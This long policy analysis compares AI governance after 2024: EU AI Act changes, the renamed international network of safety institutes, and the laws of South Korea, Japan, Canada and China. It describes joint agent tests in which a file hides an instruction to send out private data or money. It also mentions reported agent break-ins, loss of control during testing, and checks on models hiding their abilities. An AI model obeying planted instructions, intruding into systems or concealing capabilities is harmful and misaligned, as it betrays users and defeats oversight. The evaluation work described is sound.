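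If the exclusion applies, the act does not cover testing before release, which is when loss of control has actually occurred. The AI Office could act once a company released the model, but the model might already have done damage during a test.

The AI Office also has limited staff for such investigations. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. The Omnibus requires that the office receive adequate resources but does not set an amount.

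The known enforcement steps so far are requests for information and public warnings. They already go further than anything the British or American testing bodies can do on their own authority. It is still unknown whether the AI Office would fine a leading American developer or recall its model.

### A hiring system and a frontier model

Suppose that in March 2027 one company starts selling a program in the EU that ranks job applicants, and another releases a frontier model there.

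| Date | Hiring program | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | No high-risk duties yet | All duties for models with systemic risk apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin, but this program is exempt unless its design changes significantly | No change |
| 2 August 2030 | Must comply if meant for public authorities; otherwise still exempt | No change |

The developer of a frontier model must test it for dangers such as help with weapons and loss of control, reduce the risks found, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine the developer from the first day.

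Under the original AI Act, the company selling the hiring program would also have had to meet its duties from the first day. Now it can sell the program to private employers without ever meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If it had first released the same program in January 2028, all the high-risk duties would have applied.

Applicants would still have some protection. Since February 2025, the program has been banned from inferring their emotions in a video interview. Equality law forbids employers to discriminate, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions. But the AI Act would not require the company to check its training data for bias or design the program so that a person can oversee it.

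This gap would remain even if the hiring program were built on the frontier model. The model's developer must consider risks to fundamental rights, but only those large enough to count as systemic, so it has no duty to check how one employer's program ranks candidates.

### The Commission's case and its critics

The lawmakers wrote in the Omnibus that they were simplifying the rules "without reducing the level of protection". The Commission argues that the high-risk requirements will be almost the same when they take effect, and that companies will be better able to meet them with standards to follow. It also expects lower costs and says that 8,250 more companies will benefit from measures previously limited to smaller firms. The new bans and the AI Office's wider powers are evidence that not all the changes favoured industry.

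Civil society groups had rejected this reasoning before the proposal appeared. In November 2025, 127 organisations, including digital rights groups and trade unions, called the Commission's plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They also objected to changes to data protection law, which the Commission proposed separately from its changes to the AI Act.

The AI Act requires developers to register a system that operates in a sensitive area even if they decide it is not high-risk. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement. The EU's data protection authorities warned in January 2026 that this would weaken accountability and tempt developers to classify systems as not high-risk when they should not. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement in a shorter form.

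Critics had less success opposing the delay. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption for systems sold before December 2027 a "loophole", according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a website on AI liability. Even Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said his preference "would have been no extension", as quoted in *Brussels bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps days before Pope Leo’s AI encyclical*. He accepted the extension because companies, citizens and the authorities enforcing the rules needed certainty.

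The missing standards are a good reason for some delay, since vague duties are hard to follow and to enforce fairly. But that does not justify keeping programs sold during the delay exempt after the standards are ready. Lawmakers could have given older systems a year or two to comply, as they did for older general-purpose models. Under the exemption, a private employer could still be using such a program in 2035, and an applicant who suspected discrimination would have to prove it without the records that the AI Act requires of newer systems.

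## Countries that kept the word safety, and the network that dropped it

Britain, the United States and eight other members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done. South Korea, Japan and Canada kept the word for their own institutes, while China uses a word that can mean either safety or security. The laws of these four countries differ so much that the word is a poor guide to what developers have to do.

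### The network's founding

The leaders at the Seoul summit had said they wanted such a network. The US AI Safety Institute became its first chair, and American officials hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, was not a member.

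In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". They agreed to work on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, regularly updated and reproducible. These standards apply to assessments of any risk and do not give priority to weapons, loss of control or discrimination.

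In San Francisco, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and impersonation. South Korea offered $1.8 million a year for four years. The American share of $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

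The United States dealt with weapons separately, using the occasion to announce a taskforce of its own defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies. The US AI Safety Institute would lead the taskforce in testing models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. National security was therefore already an important part of American work under the "safety" label.

### Three joint tests

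The network ran three joint tests under its old name. It used them mainly to study how to test models, because institutes that use slightly different methods can get quite different results from the same model.

For the first test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined the general academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its ability in several languages, and whether it made things up when it should have relied on a supplied text. In the second, completed by February 2025, members gave models more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards.

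The third test covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The network published the results in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task in the part that Singapore led:

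- A user asks the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- A user makes an innocent request, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send private data or money to someone else. The agent should ignore the instruction.
- A user makes an innocent but risky request. For example, the agent has to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

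The tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could do real damage. Two other models judged what each agent did, and people then checked the judgments. In English, agents passed about 40 per cent of the tasks. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, compared with up to 99 per cent in the earlier test of conversations, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differed. Some failures showed a lack of skill rather than a danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools. The judging models disagreed with the human reviewers in about a quarter of cases.

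For the cyber part, the British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on public hacking benchmarks and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and write produced almost no extra successes. However, agents ran into faults in the test computers in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their ability.

The joint tests covered several kinds of misuse and some social harms, but not biological or chemical weapons or whether a model would evade human control. It is unclear whether the United States took part in the third test. The report names nine participants, not including the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries.

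### The network's new name

The British government confirmed the renaming on 9 December 2025, after the members had met in San Diego. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members stayed the same, and Britain became the coordinator, although the Americans had hosted the meeting.

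The trade publication MLex noted the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British government said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with AI, but did not explain why "safety" was removed. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress".

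The American explanation was more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although CAISI did not get that name until seven months later.

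Other members also applied the new name to earlier work. Seah and colleagues published the full report on the third test under that name in January 2026, six months after the results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page on the same test, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), now attributes it to the renamed network.

### The network's work since the renaming

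Joint testing continued on a smaller scale. In January 2026 the Korean and Singaporean institutes finished testing whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks, as Werner (2026) reported in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*. Their test built on the third joint test, in which agents struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, according to Singapore AISI.

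The network turned to guidance for evaluators. In February 2026 it published a list of points on which members agreed, summarised in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide in advance what they are measuring, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others.

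The members and companies at San Diego did not settle whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how what a test measures could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk; a mathematics benchmark, for instance, does not. But a safety institute would normally need a risk model to justify a test, while a measurement body can do without one.

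The first full guide followed in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade automatically. It explains how to choose a benchmark, get a model to perform at its best, and find errors in a test. An evaluator should check, for example, whether a model saw the questions in training and whether automatic grades match human ones.

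The guide does not cover several methods that matter most for severe risks:

- Red-teaming of a model's safeguards.
- Human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search. Researchers use them to study help with weapons.
- Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its operator.
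- Tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them too.

The network said it might cover these subjects later, and its members planned to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Starting with the simplest tests is reasonable for a first guide, but it meant that when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, the network had no agreed guide to testing whether a model would do this.

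The change of name did not end any joint testing for loss of control, because the earlier joint tests had not covered it either. The change affected the network's stated purpose more than its work, and the network had no power to bind anyone under either name. In 2024 its members had set out to understand safety risks and ways to reduce them. By 2026 they described their main task as measuring what advanced AI can do, and left each government to decide which results were cause for concern.

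### South Korea

South Korea kept the word "safety" and backed it with law. The government promulgated the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the act took effect a year later. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the act's purpose is to protect "human rights and dignity" while "strengthening national competitiveness".

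Article 12 of the act provides for an AI Safety Institute and defines AI safety as a condition in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from AI risks and society's trust in AI is maintained. *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship*, by the institute's director, Kim (2025), divides these risks into faulty AI, misuse and social risks. Its examples, taken from the international scientific report, include loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, bias and privacy.

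Article 32, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) translates as "Obligation to ensure AI safety", is for the largest models. It applies only if a system meets all three of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it uses cutting-edge technology;
- it is likely to affect people's fundamental rights widely and significantly.

The developer must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the ministry, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The ministry also drafted a notice with incident-handling rules and reporting deadlines, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

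South Korea took its computing threshold from the United States. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the American figure and California's law, and sets a limit ten times higher than the EU's. Biden's reporting threshold thus became part of Korean law after Trump had revoked Biden's order.

The three conditions mention neither weapons nor loss of control, but the technology news outlet Digital Today reported that the safety duty aims to prevent major damage if highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called their country the first to set safety requirements for frontier AI by law. The claim is true only of individual countries, because the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025 and California's law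 since 1 January 2026.

The act also covers social harms. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and clearly label deepfakes. "High-impact" systems, in areas such as hiring, lending, health care and criminal investigation, require a risk management plan, human oversight and records kept for five years. Developers may also choose to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, and the ministry gives sex discrimination against job applicants as an example. Public bodies must favour products that have been assessed.

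The ministry then interpreted "high-impact" narrowly. According to Digital Today, it excludes any system in which a person takes part in the final decision, because it considers such a system controllable. A program that ranks job applicants for a manager could therefore be exempt from the duties. ZUM News reported that, according to the government, the only systems that currently qualified were vehicles able to drive themselves without human help in at least some conditions.

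The penalties are also small. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies can be fined for ignoring an order to correct a violation, according to the law firm BKL. The ministry is putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises exporters that the ministry favours "minimum regulation".

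Korean critics attacked the draft decree from both sides. Lee's article *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025) included both criticisms in its headline, "Effectively unregulated" and "Detrimental to competitiveness". ITIF, an American think tank that favours innovation, praised the act's support for industry in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). But it objected to the computing threshold as a blunt tool and wanted the government to judge how systems perform instead of demanding reports.

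The first group of critics is right about the fines and, for now, about hiring and lending. But South Korea legally requires developers of very large models to report on the models' risks, a duty that American federal law does not impose. It added this requirement while trying to become, in the words of its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, "one of the world's top three AI powers".

### Japan

Japan's government founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, within a public agency for information technology, and has kept the name. The institute took part in the network's joint tests and publishes guides for companies. Its September 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety covers subjects including toxic output, disinformation, fairness, privacy, security and high-risk uses. The guide addresses both misuse and social harms, but is voluntary for companies.

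The law passed in May 2025 has a different label, shortened in English to the AI Promotion Act. Its main purpose is to increase AI research and the use of AI. Parliament also recognised that improper use could lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It told the government to write guidelines in line with international norms and to investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights. The act does not name loss of control or set special duties for the most capable models.

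The AI Promotion Act requires companies that use or develop AI to cooperate with government measures, but sets no penalty for refusing. Officials can give a company guidance and advice, and can publish what they find, which may matter to a company that cares about its reputation. To impose a fine or a ban, they would have to use another law, such as the one on personal data.

Japan therefore never had a binding rule on frontier models to repeal. A developer could ignore every recommendation of the Japanese institute without breaking any AI law, so the institute's name alone is a poor reason to group Japan with South Korea.

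### Canada

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. The Canadian institute still had "safety" in its name in July 2026, when it published advice for the network on what evaluators should disclose. It argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on weapons or cyberattacks. It also helped fund the British-led Alignment Project, so its work extends to loss of control.

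The government had also meant to pass a binding law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it proposed in 2022 as part of a larger bill, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, including biased results. Fines for the most serious offences could have reached C$25 million or 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

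The bill lapsed with all other unfinished government bills in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the governor general ended the parliamentary session on his advice. The immediate cause was a crisis in Canada's governing party, although the timing makes it look like part of the same policy shift as Trump's revocation of Biden's order two weeks later. The bill had also been in trouble for some time because critics complained that it left too much for later regulations to define.

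Canada's policy after the April 2025 election fits the wider retreat from safety language more closely. The new government appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. It did not bring the bill back that year, so Canada kept a safety institute that could study the risks of AI but lost a proposed law that would have made companies reduce them.

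### China and the word anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so Chinese officials did not have to choose between them. English translators write "food safety" for *shipin anquan*, but "national security" for *guojia anquan* and "cybersecurity" for *wangluo anquan*. China's main document on AI risk is officially titled the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English, but "AI Security Governance Framework" would be an equally correct translation. Cybersecurity bodies issued the document, which might have been a reason to prefer "security".

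The distinction is easier to make in Korean. In his slides, Kim uses separate words for AI safety (*anjeon*), AI security (*boan*) and national security (*anbo*). *Anjeon* comes from the same two Chinese characters as *anquan* but has a narrower meaning. Translations still vary, and Shin & Kim's English summary uses "stability" where the Korean ministry uses "safety".

Word order can also change in translation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions presented itself as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*. Counting such words in English texts would partly measure translators' choices.

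The risks named in the Chinese framework are better evidence. Version 2.0, which China's national cyber emergency centre and its partners released in September 2025, covers all three main kinds of harm. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and make cyberattacks easier. It discusses discrimination, job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots. It also covers the possible loss of human control over AI, and makes preventing this one of its principles. The first version, from 2024, already described AI systems that might copy themselves and compete with people for control.

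The framework is only a recommendation, though. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination and must not produce content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the government. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass an *anquan* assessment and register their algorithms. The technical standard for these assessments deals mainly with political content, discrimination, and violations of people's rights. Since September 2025, another rule has required labels on AI-generated content.

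The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a loss of control during internal testing, as in the American incidents of 2026. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it assigns this work to the state and does not list tests that developers must carry out.

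Chinese law is therefore strict about some social harms and about political speech, which few other governments would count as a safety problem. The framework is more explicit about weapons and loss of control than the American accord of September 2026, but it lacks the force of the 2023 rules.

### Four countries compared

| Country | Label | Misuse | Loss of control | Social harms | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
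| South Korea | Safety, in the law and the institute's name | Among the institute's subjects | Reported aim of the duty for very large models | Deepfakes, hiring, lending; "high-impact" read narrowly | Binding, with small fines, mostly deferred |
| Japan | Safety for the institute, promotion for the law | Crime | Not named in the law | Personal data and copyright in the law; fairness in guidance | Duty to cooperate, no penalties |
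| Canada | Safety, in the institute's name | Weapons and cyberattacks in the institute's advice | Funding for alignment research | Biased results in the failed bill | None from the failed bill |
| China | *Anquan*, safety or security | Weapons and cyberattacks in the framework | Named in the framework | Discrimination and forbidden content | Framework voluntary; rules for public services binding |

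Some governments kept the word "safety" after 2024, but not all of them gave it legal force. South Korea promoted its AI industry and added duties for frontier developers in the same law.

Four countries are too few to show how common each pattern is, especially since three belong to the same network and all four have large technology sectors. Some of the evidence also predates the shift away from safety language. The Korean parliament passed its act in December 2024, and the Japanese and Canadian institutes got their names that year or earlier. A government can keep an existing name without making a decision, so keeping one is weak evidence that it considered and rejected the newer vocabulary.

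The Chinese framework and the Korean decree are more informative because officials wrote both after the Paris summit. The Chinese framework still lists loss of control as a risk. The Korean ministry kept the safety duty for very large models, but it raised the threshold for classifying a system as high-impact and postponed most fines. When the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest, the ministry will have to decide whether to investigate a foreign developer over a duty that carries a maximum fine of about $20,000.

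## Why governments changed their language, and whether the words matter

Governments began to change how they talked about AI before Donald Trump returned to office. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. They were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", according to the Australian government's copy of the Seoul texts. This was also before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. Events in 2025 therefore explain only part of the shift.

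### The possible causes and their timing

A change of government best explains the sudden break in American policy. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and his party had promised the repeal in July 2024. This explanation works less well for Britain, where Labour took office that same month promising binding rules for frontier developers, but renamed the AI Safety Institute seven months later. It also works less well for France, which had the same president throughout.

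Other governments may have been reacting to Trump. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) suggests that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington were more hesitant to push AI policies he disliked. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". Its main concerns were the strain on power grids and the risk that some would miss out on the technology. Two years earlier, the G7 had asked developers to test whether their models could copy themselves.

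Economic rivalry with China was already strong in 2023, when China signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it can explain the change only if it grew afterwards, which it probably did. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop highly capable AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and Nvidia's shares suffered record losses a week later. The release came too late to cause the repeal or the French summit's change of name, but it may have affected the mood in Paris three weeks later, and it fits the American testing centre's later interest in Chinese models.

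Industry lobbying fits the earlier dates better. Around mid-2022, France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023, it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that the act "could kill Mistral". Kraus thinks these events help explain France's reversal, but President Macron had supported technology companies since 2017 and may have needed little persuading.

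Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the American repeal, because the leading AI companies had not objected in principle to reporting regularly to the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic emphasised national security in their proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. But the companies wrote these proposals after Trump had ordered the plan, so they may have been adapting to the administration's priorities as well as trying to influence them.

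Technology leaders became more enthusiastic in public. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts by seven executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025. Over time, five of the seven expressed more faith in technology as the answer to social problems. In 13 of the texts, the writers acknowledged concerns about AI but then justified the risks or offered technological solutions. The sample is small, and the writers may have been addressing different audiences rather than changing their minds.

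A backlash against content moderation, meaning the removal or labelling of false or offensive material online, helps explain which subjects American officials dropped. In April 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. Three months later the Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk. The backlash may also have reached Britain. Three days after Vice President Vance attacked European rules on online speech, the British government announced that its renamed institute would not focus on "freedom of speech". The backlash is unlikely to explain Seoul, because Biden's government was still working on disinformation and discrimination at home.

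Governments did not consistently pay more attention to severe risks as evidence of dangerous capabilities grew. Ministers at Seoul described these risks more precisely than at Bletchley, but the signatories in Paris left them out less than two weeks after a major scientific report had described them. The evidence better explains why Britain chose the word "security". In a letter on the UK Parliament's website, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the same report when arguing that the institute should prepare for future risks. Some of the most striking evidence came later, including the institute's finding, cited in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), that models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience. By 2026 such abilities, and then a series of break-ins by AI agents, had brought testing back onto the White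 House's agenda.

Governments may also have been returning to older priorities. Kraus found that G7 statements from 2016 to 2018 mostly emphasised AI's benefits, and that concern about risk rose sharply only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) likewise found that national AI strategies centred on economic competitiveness and scientific leadership, and that 45 per cent included national security as an objective. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Seoul as the point where the summits moved beyond frontier laboratories to the use of AI across the economy.

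Economic ambition and lobbying are therefore the explanations that best fit the change at Seoul. The later change came faster and with more hostility to work on social harms because of Trump's election and the backlash against content moderation, but evidence of dangerous capabilities kept some work on misuse going.

### The argument that labels are superficial

Some people think the change of name matters little. Their argument has three steps:

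1. The work of a public body depends on its mandate, powers, staff and access to AI models.
2. A government can change the body's name without changing any of these.
3. The name is therefore poor evidence of which risks the body covers.

The British institute's work supports this argument. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, interpreted the institute's new name as a sign of less concern with existential risks, but the institute continued to study loss of control and paid other researchers to work on it. In the United States, the number of companies with announced testing agreements rose from two to five after the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. Canada's institute kept the word "safety" in its name, but a proposed Canadian law that would have required companies to reduce risks did not pass.

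However, governments rarely change only the name. Kyle excluded bias from the British institute's focus the same day he renamed it, and CAISI received the task of opposing foreign regulation. A new name is therefore a good reason to read the new mandate, though the name itself cannot show what the mandate contains.

### The argument that labels steer the work

Others expect a new name to change an institution gradually:

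1. A mandate leaves officials to choose among many possible projects, partners and recruits.
2. Officials and job applicants treat the name as a sign of what ministers want.
3. Ministers find it easier to justify spending on work that fits the name.
4. Over several years, the work therefore moves towards the label.

Some evidence suggests that the change in language matters. In 2025 NIST removed "AI safety" from the skills it expected of CAISI's outside partners, which could discourage safety researchers from applying. When the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security.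 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the renaming gave affected members of the public less opportunity to challenge decisions about AI.

None of this shows that the name caused the change. The ministers who choose a name also choose the mandate, the budget and often the director, so the work might have moved in the same direction under the old name. The British government told officials that bias was no longer a priority, so they did not have to infer it from the word "security". The British institute also funded alignment research after its renaming, although alignment is usually considered a safety subject.

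The argument that labels matter is plausible, but the British and American cases cannot separate the effect of a label from the effect of the politicians who chose it. A better test would compare job advertisements, budgets and research before and after a renaming that left the mandate unchanged. The international network of institutes does not meet that condition, because its members changed its stated purpose along with its name.

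### The argument that security language protects the work

A third view is that dropping the word "safety" can save work on catastrophic risks:

1. Some influential American politicians associate "AI safety" with censorship or left-wing social policy.
2. Few of them oppose protecting the country from cyberattacks or biological weapons.
3. Many tests for these dangers are the same under either name.
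4. Officials can therefore protect the tests by calling them security work.

One reason to take this seriously, according to Kraus, is that the Trump administration's dislike of some subjects called "AI safety" might make it distrust all discussion of AI risk, even when only a small part was politically sensitive. CAISI survived, and two Republicans in Congress, Ted Budd and Jay Obernolte, later defended it.

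But using the word "security" did not protect work on every kind of catastrophic risk. CAISI's mandate named cyber, biological and chemical dangers but not loss of control. The word also did not keep politicians from interfering. The White House removed one of the centre's directors after four days, and officials reportedly told staff to pause public reports on AI models.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* raises the more basic objection that when politicians treat leadership in AI as essential to national security, almost any rule that slows American companies can look like a threat to the country. The same language that protects a testing team can then be used to block laws requiring companies to cooperate with that team. Security language may have helped CAISI keep its voluntary tests, but it did not restore the reporting duty that Trump removed.

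### Adversaries, accidents and secrecy

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of *securitisation*, the process by which politicians turn an issue into a matter of security. A politician or official presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their country, and calls for urgent measures outside normal politics. If the audience accepts this, the government can justify actions that people would otherwise oppose, such as secrecy or exceptional powers. The theory explains how people come to treat an issue as a threat, whether or not the danger is real. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that securitisation succeeds only if legislators, the public or other relevant groups accept the message.

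By this definition, the British renaming was at most a partial securitisation. Kyle spoke of criminals and hostile states but did not ask for exceptional powers. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "secure" without identifying any threat. The American export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are a better example of securitisation, because the government used national security powers to take the models off the market.

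*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two ways of treating AI as a security issue. One focuses on an enemy and urgent action, the other on the conditions that could lead to harm and on long-term precautions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and the media, tagging passages by theme. In Biden's 2023 order, 20 per cent of the tags concerned regulation and under 2 per cent concerned militarisation. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3 and 11 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Both texts discuss national security, so the word "security" alone does not show which approach a government has taken.

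Officials who look for an enemy, such as a criminal who asks a model for help with an attack, can overlook accidents in which nobody intends harm, such as a model misunderstanding its instructions. Trump's June 2026 order has this weakness because its benchmark measures only hacking skill. A security agency can partly avoid the problem by treating the model itself as a possible opponent, as the British institute does when it checks whether models hide their abilities. This approach is less useful for accidents that involve no deception, such as when two AI systems each follow their instructions but together cause damage.

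Security work also tends to be secret. The White House, for example, has not published its testing framework. Some secrecy is reasonable whether the work is called safety or security, since a published test of weapons knowledge could help a terrorist. But if governments keep both their methods and their results secret, independent researchers cannot find mistakes in them.

Treating AI as a national security issue can also encourage countries to race each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that governments may take less care and find it harder to reach international agreements. In an extreme case, a country might attack a rival's data centres to stop it gaining a decisive lead.

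But national measures can also make other countries safer. A government might make DNA suppliers screen their orders to protect its own population from a pathogen, or make AI companies guard their models to keep them from China. The first measure would reduce the danger of a pandemic everywhere, and the second would also keep the models from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of the United States, which ended its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. The threat a government chooses therefore matters a great deal, because rival countries can cooperate against a pathogen that endangers them all but cannot all win a race for the most powerful AI.

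Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to manage AI risks through ordinary policy. They point out that reporting duties like those in Biden's order are normal in aviation and pharmaceuticals and do not require securitisation. This is true in principle, but Biden relied on a national defence law to impose his. A president who cannot get a new law through Congress may have few powers except those meant for national security.

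### What studies of policy texts have measured

The largest of these studies, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), examined 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, orders and proposals. It used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess whether each document mentioned any of 24 risks and whether it described measures against them in detail, which usually meant at least a paragraph.

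| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all documents | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
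| Several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |

The risk closest to loss of control appeared in only 38 documents in six years. American policy texts gave it little space overall, in a period that included the years when "safety" was the preferred word. The study combines all six years in these figures, so it does not show whether attention to any risk fell after Trump took office.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares the meaning of "safety" in EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang counted which words appeared within 15 words of "safety" and scored each pair on a scale where 0 means the two words appear together no more often than chance and 1 means they always appear together. The highest-scoring word was "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the US texts (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24).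 Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use the same word but regulate different things.

The European result has more data behind it than the American one. "Health" appeared in 975 passages in the European texts, while "robustness" appeared in 15 in the American texts. The program moved through the texts one word at a time, so a single use of a word would appear in 15 overlapping passages. The American score therefore probably depends on one sentence.

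In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani searched more than 500 official EU documents from January 2018 to April 2025 for 15 phrases. "Trustworthy AI" was the most common, appearing in 149 documents, with a peak in 2021. "Safe AI" was rarer but appeared every year from 2019, so the study found no EU retreat from the phrase before the Digital Omnibus. Only about 15 to 20 per cent of the documents that mentioned "trustworthy AI" were legal acts, a category that included some proposals. Deoda and Natani warn that a phrase may become less common because a broader one has replaced it. "Fair AI", for example, may disappear from the titles of policies that still require fairness.

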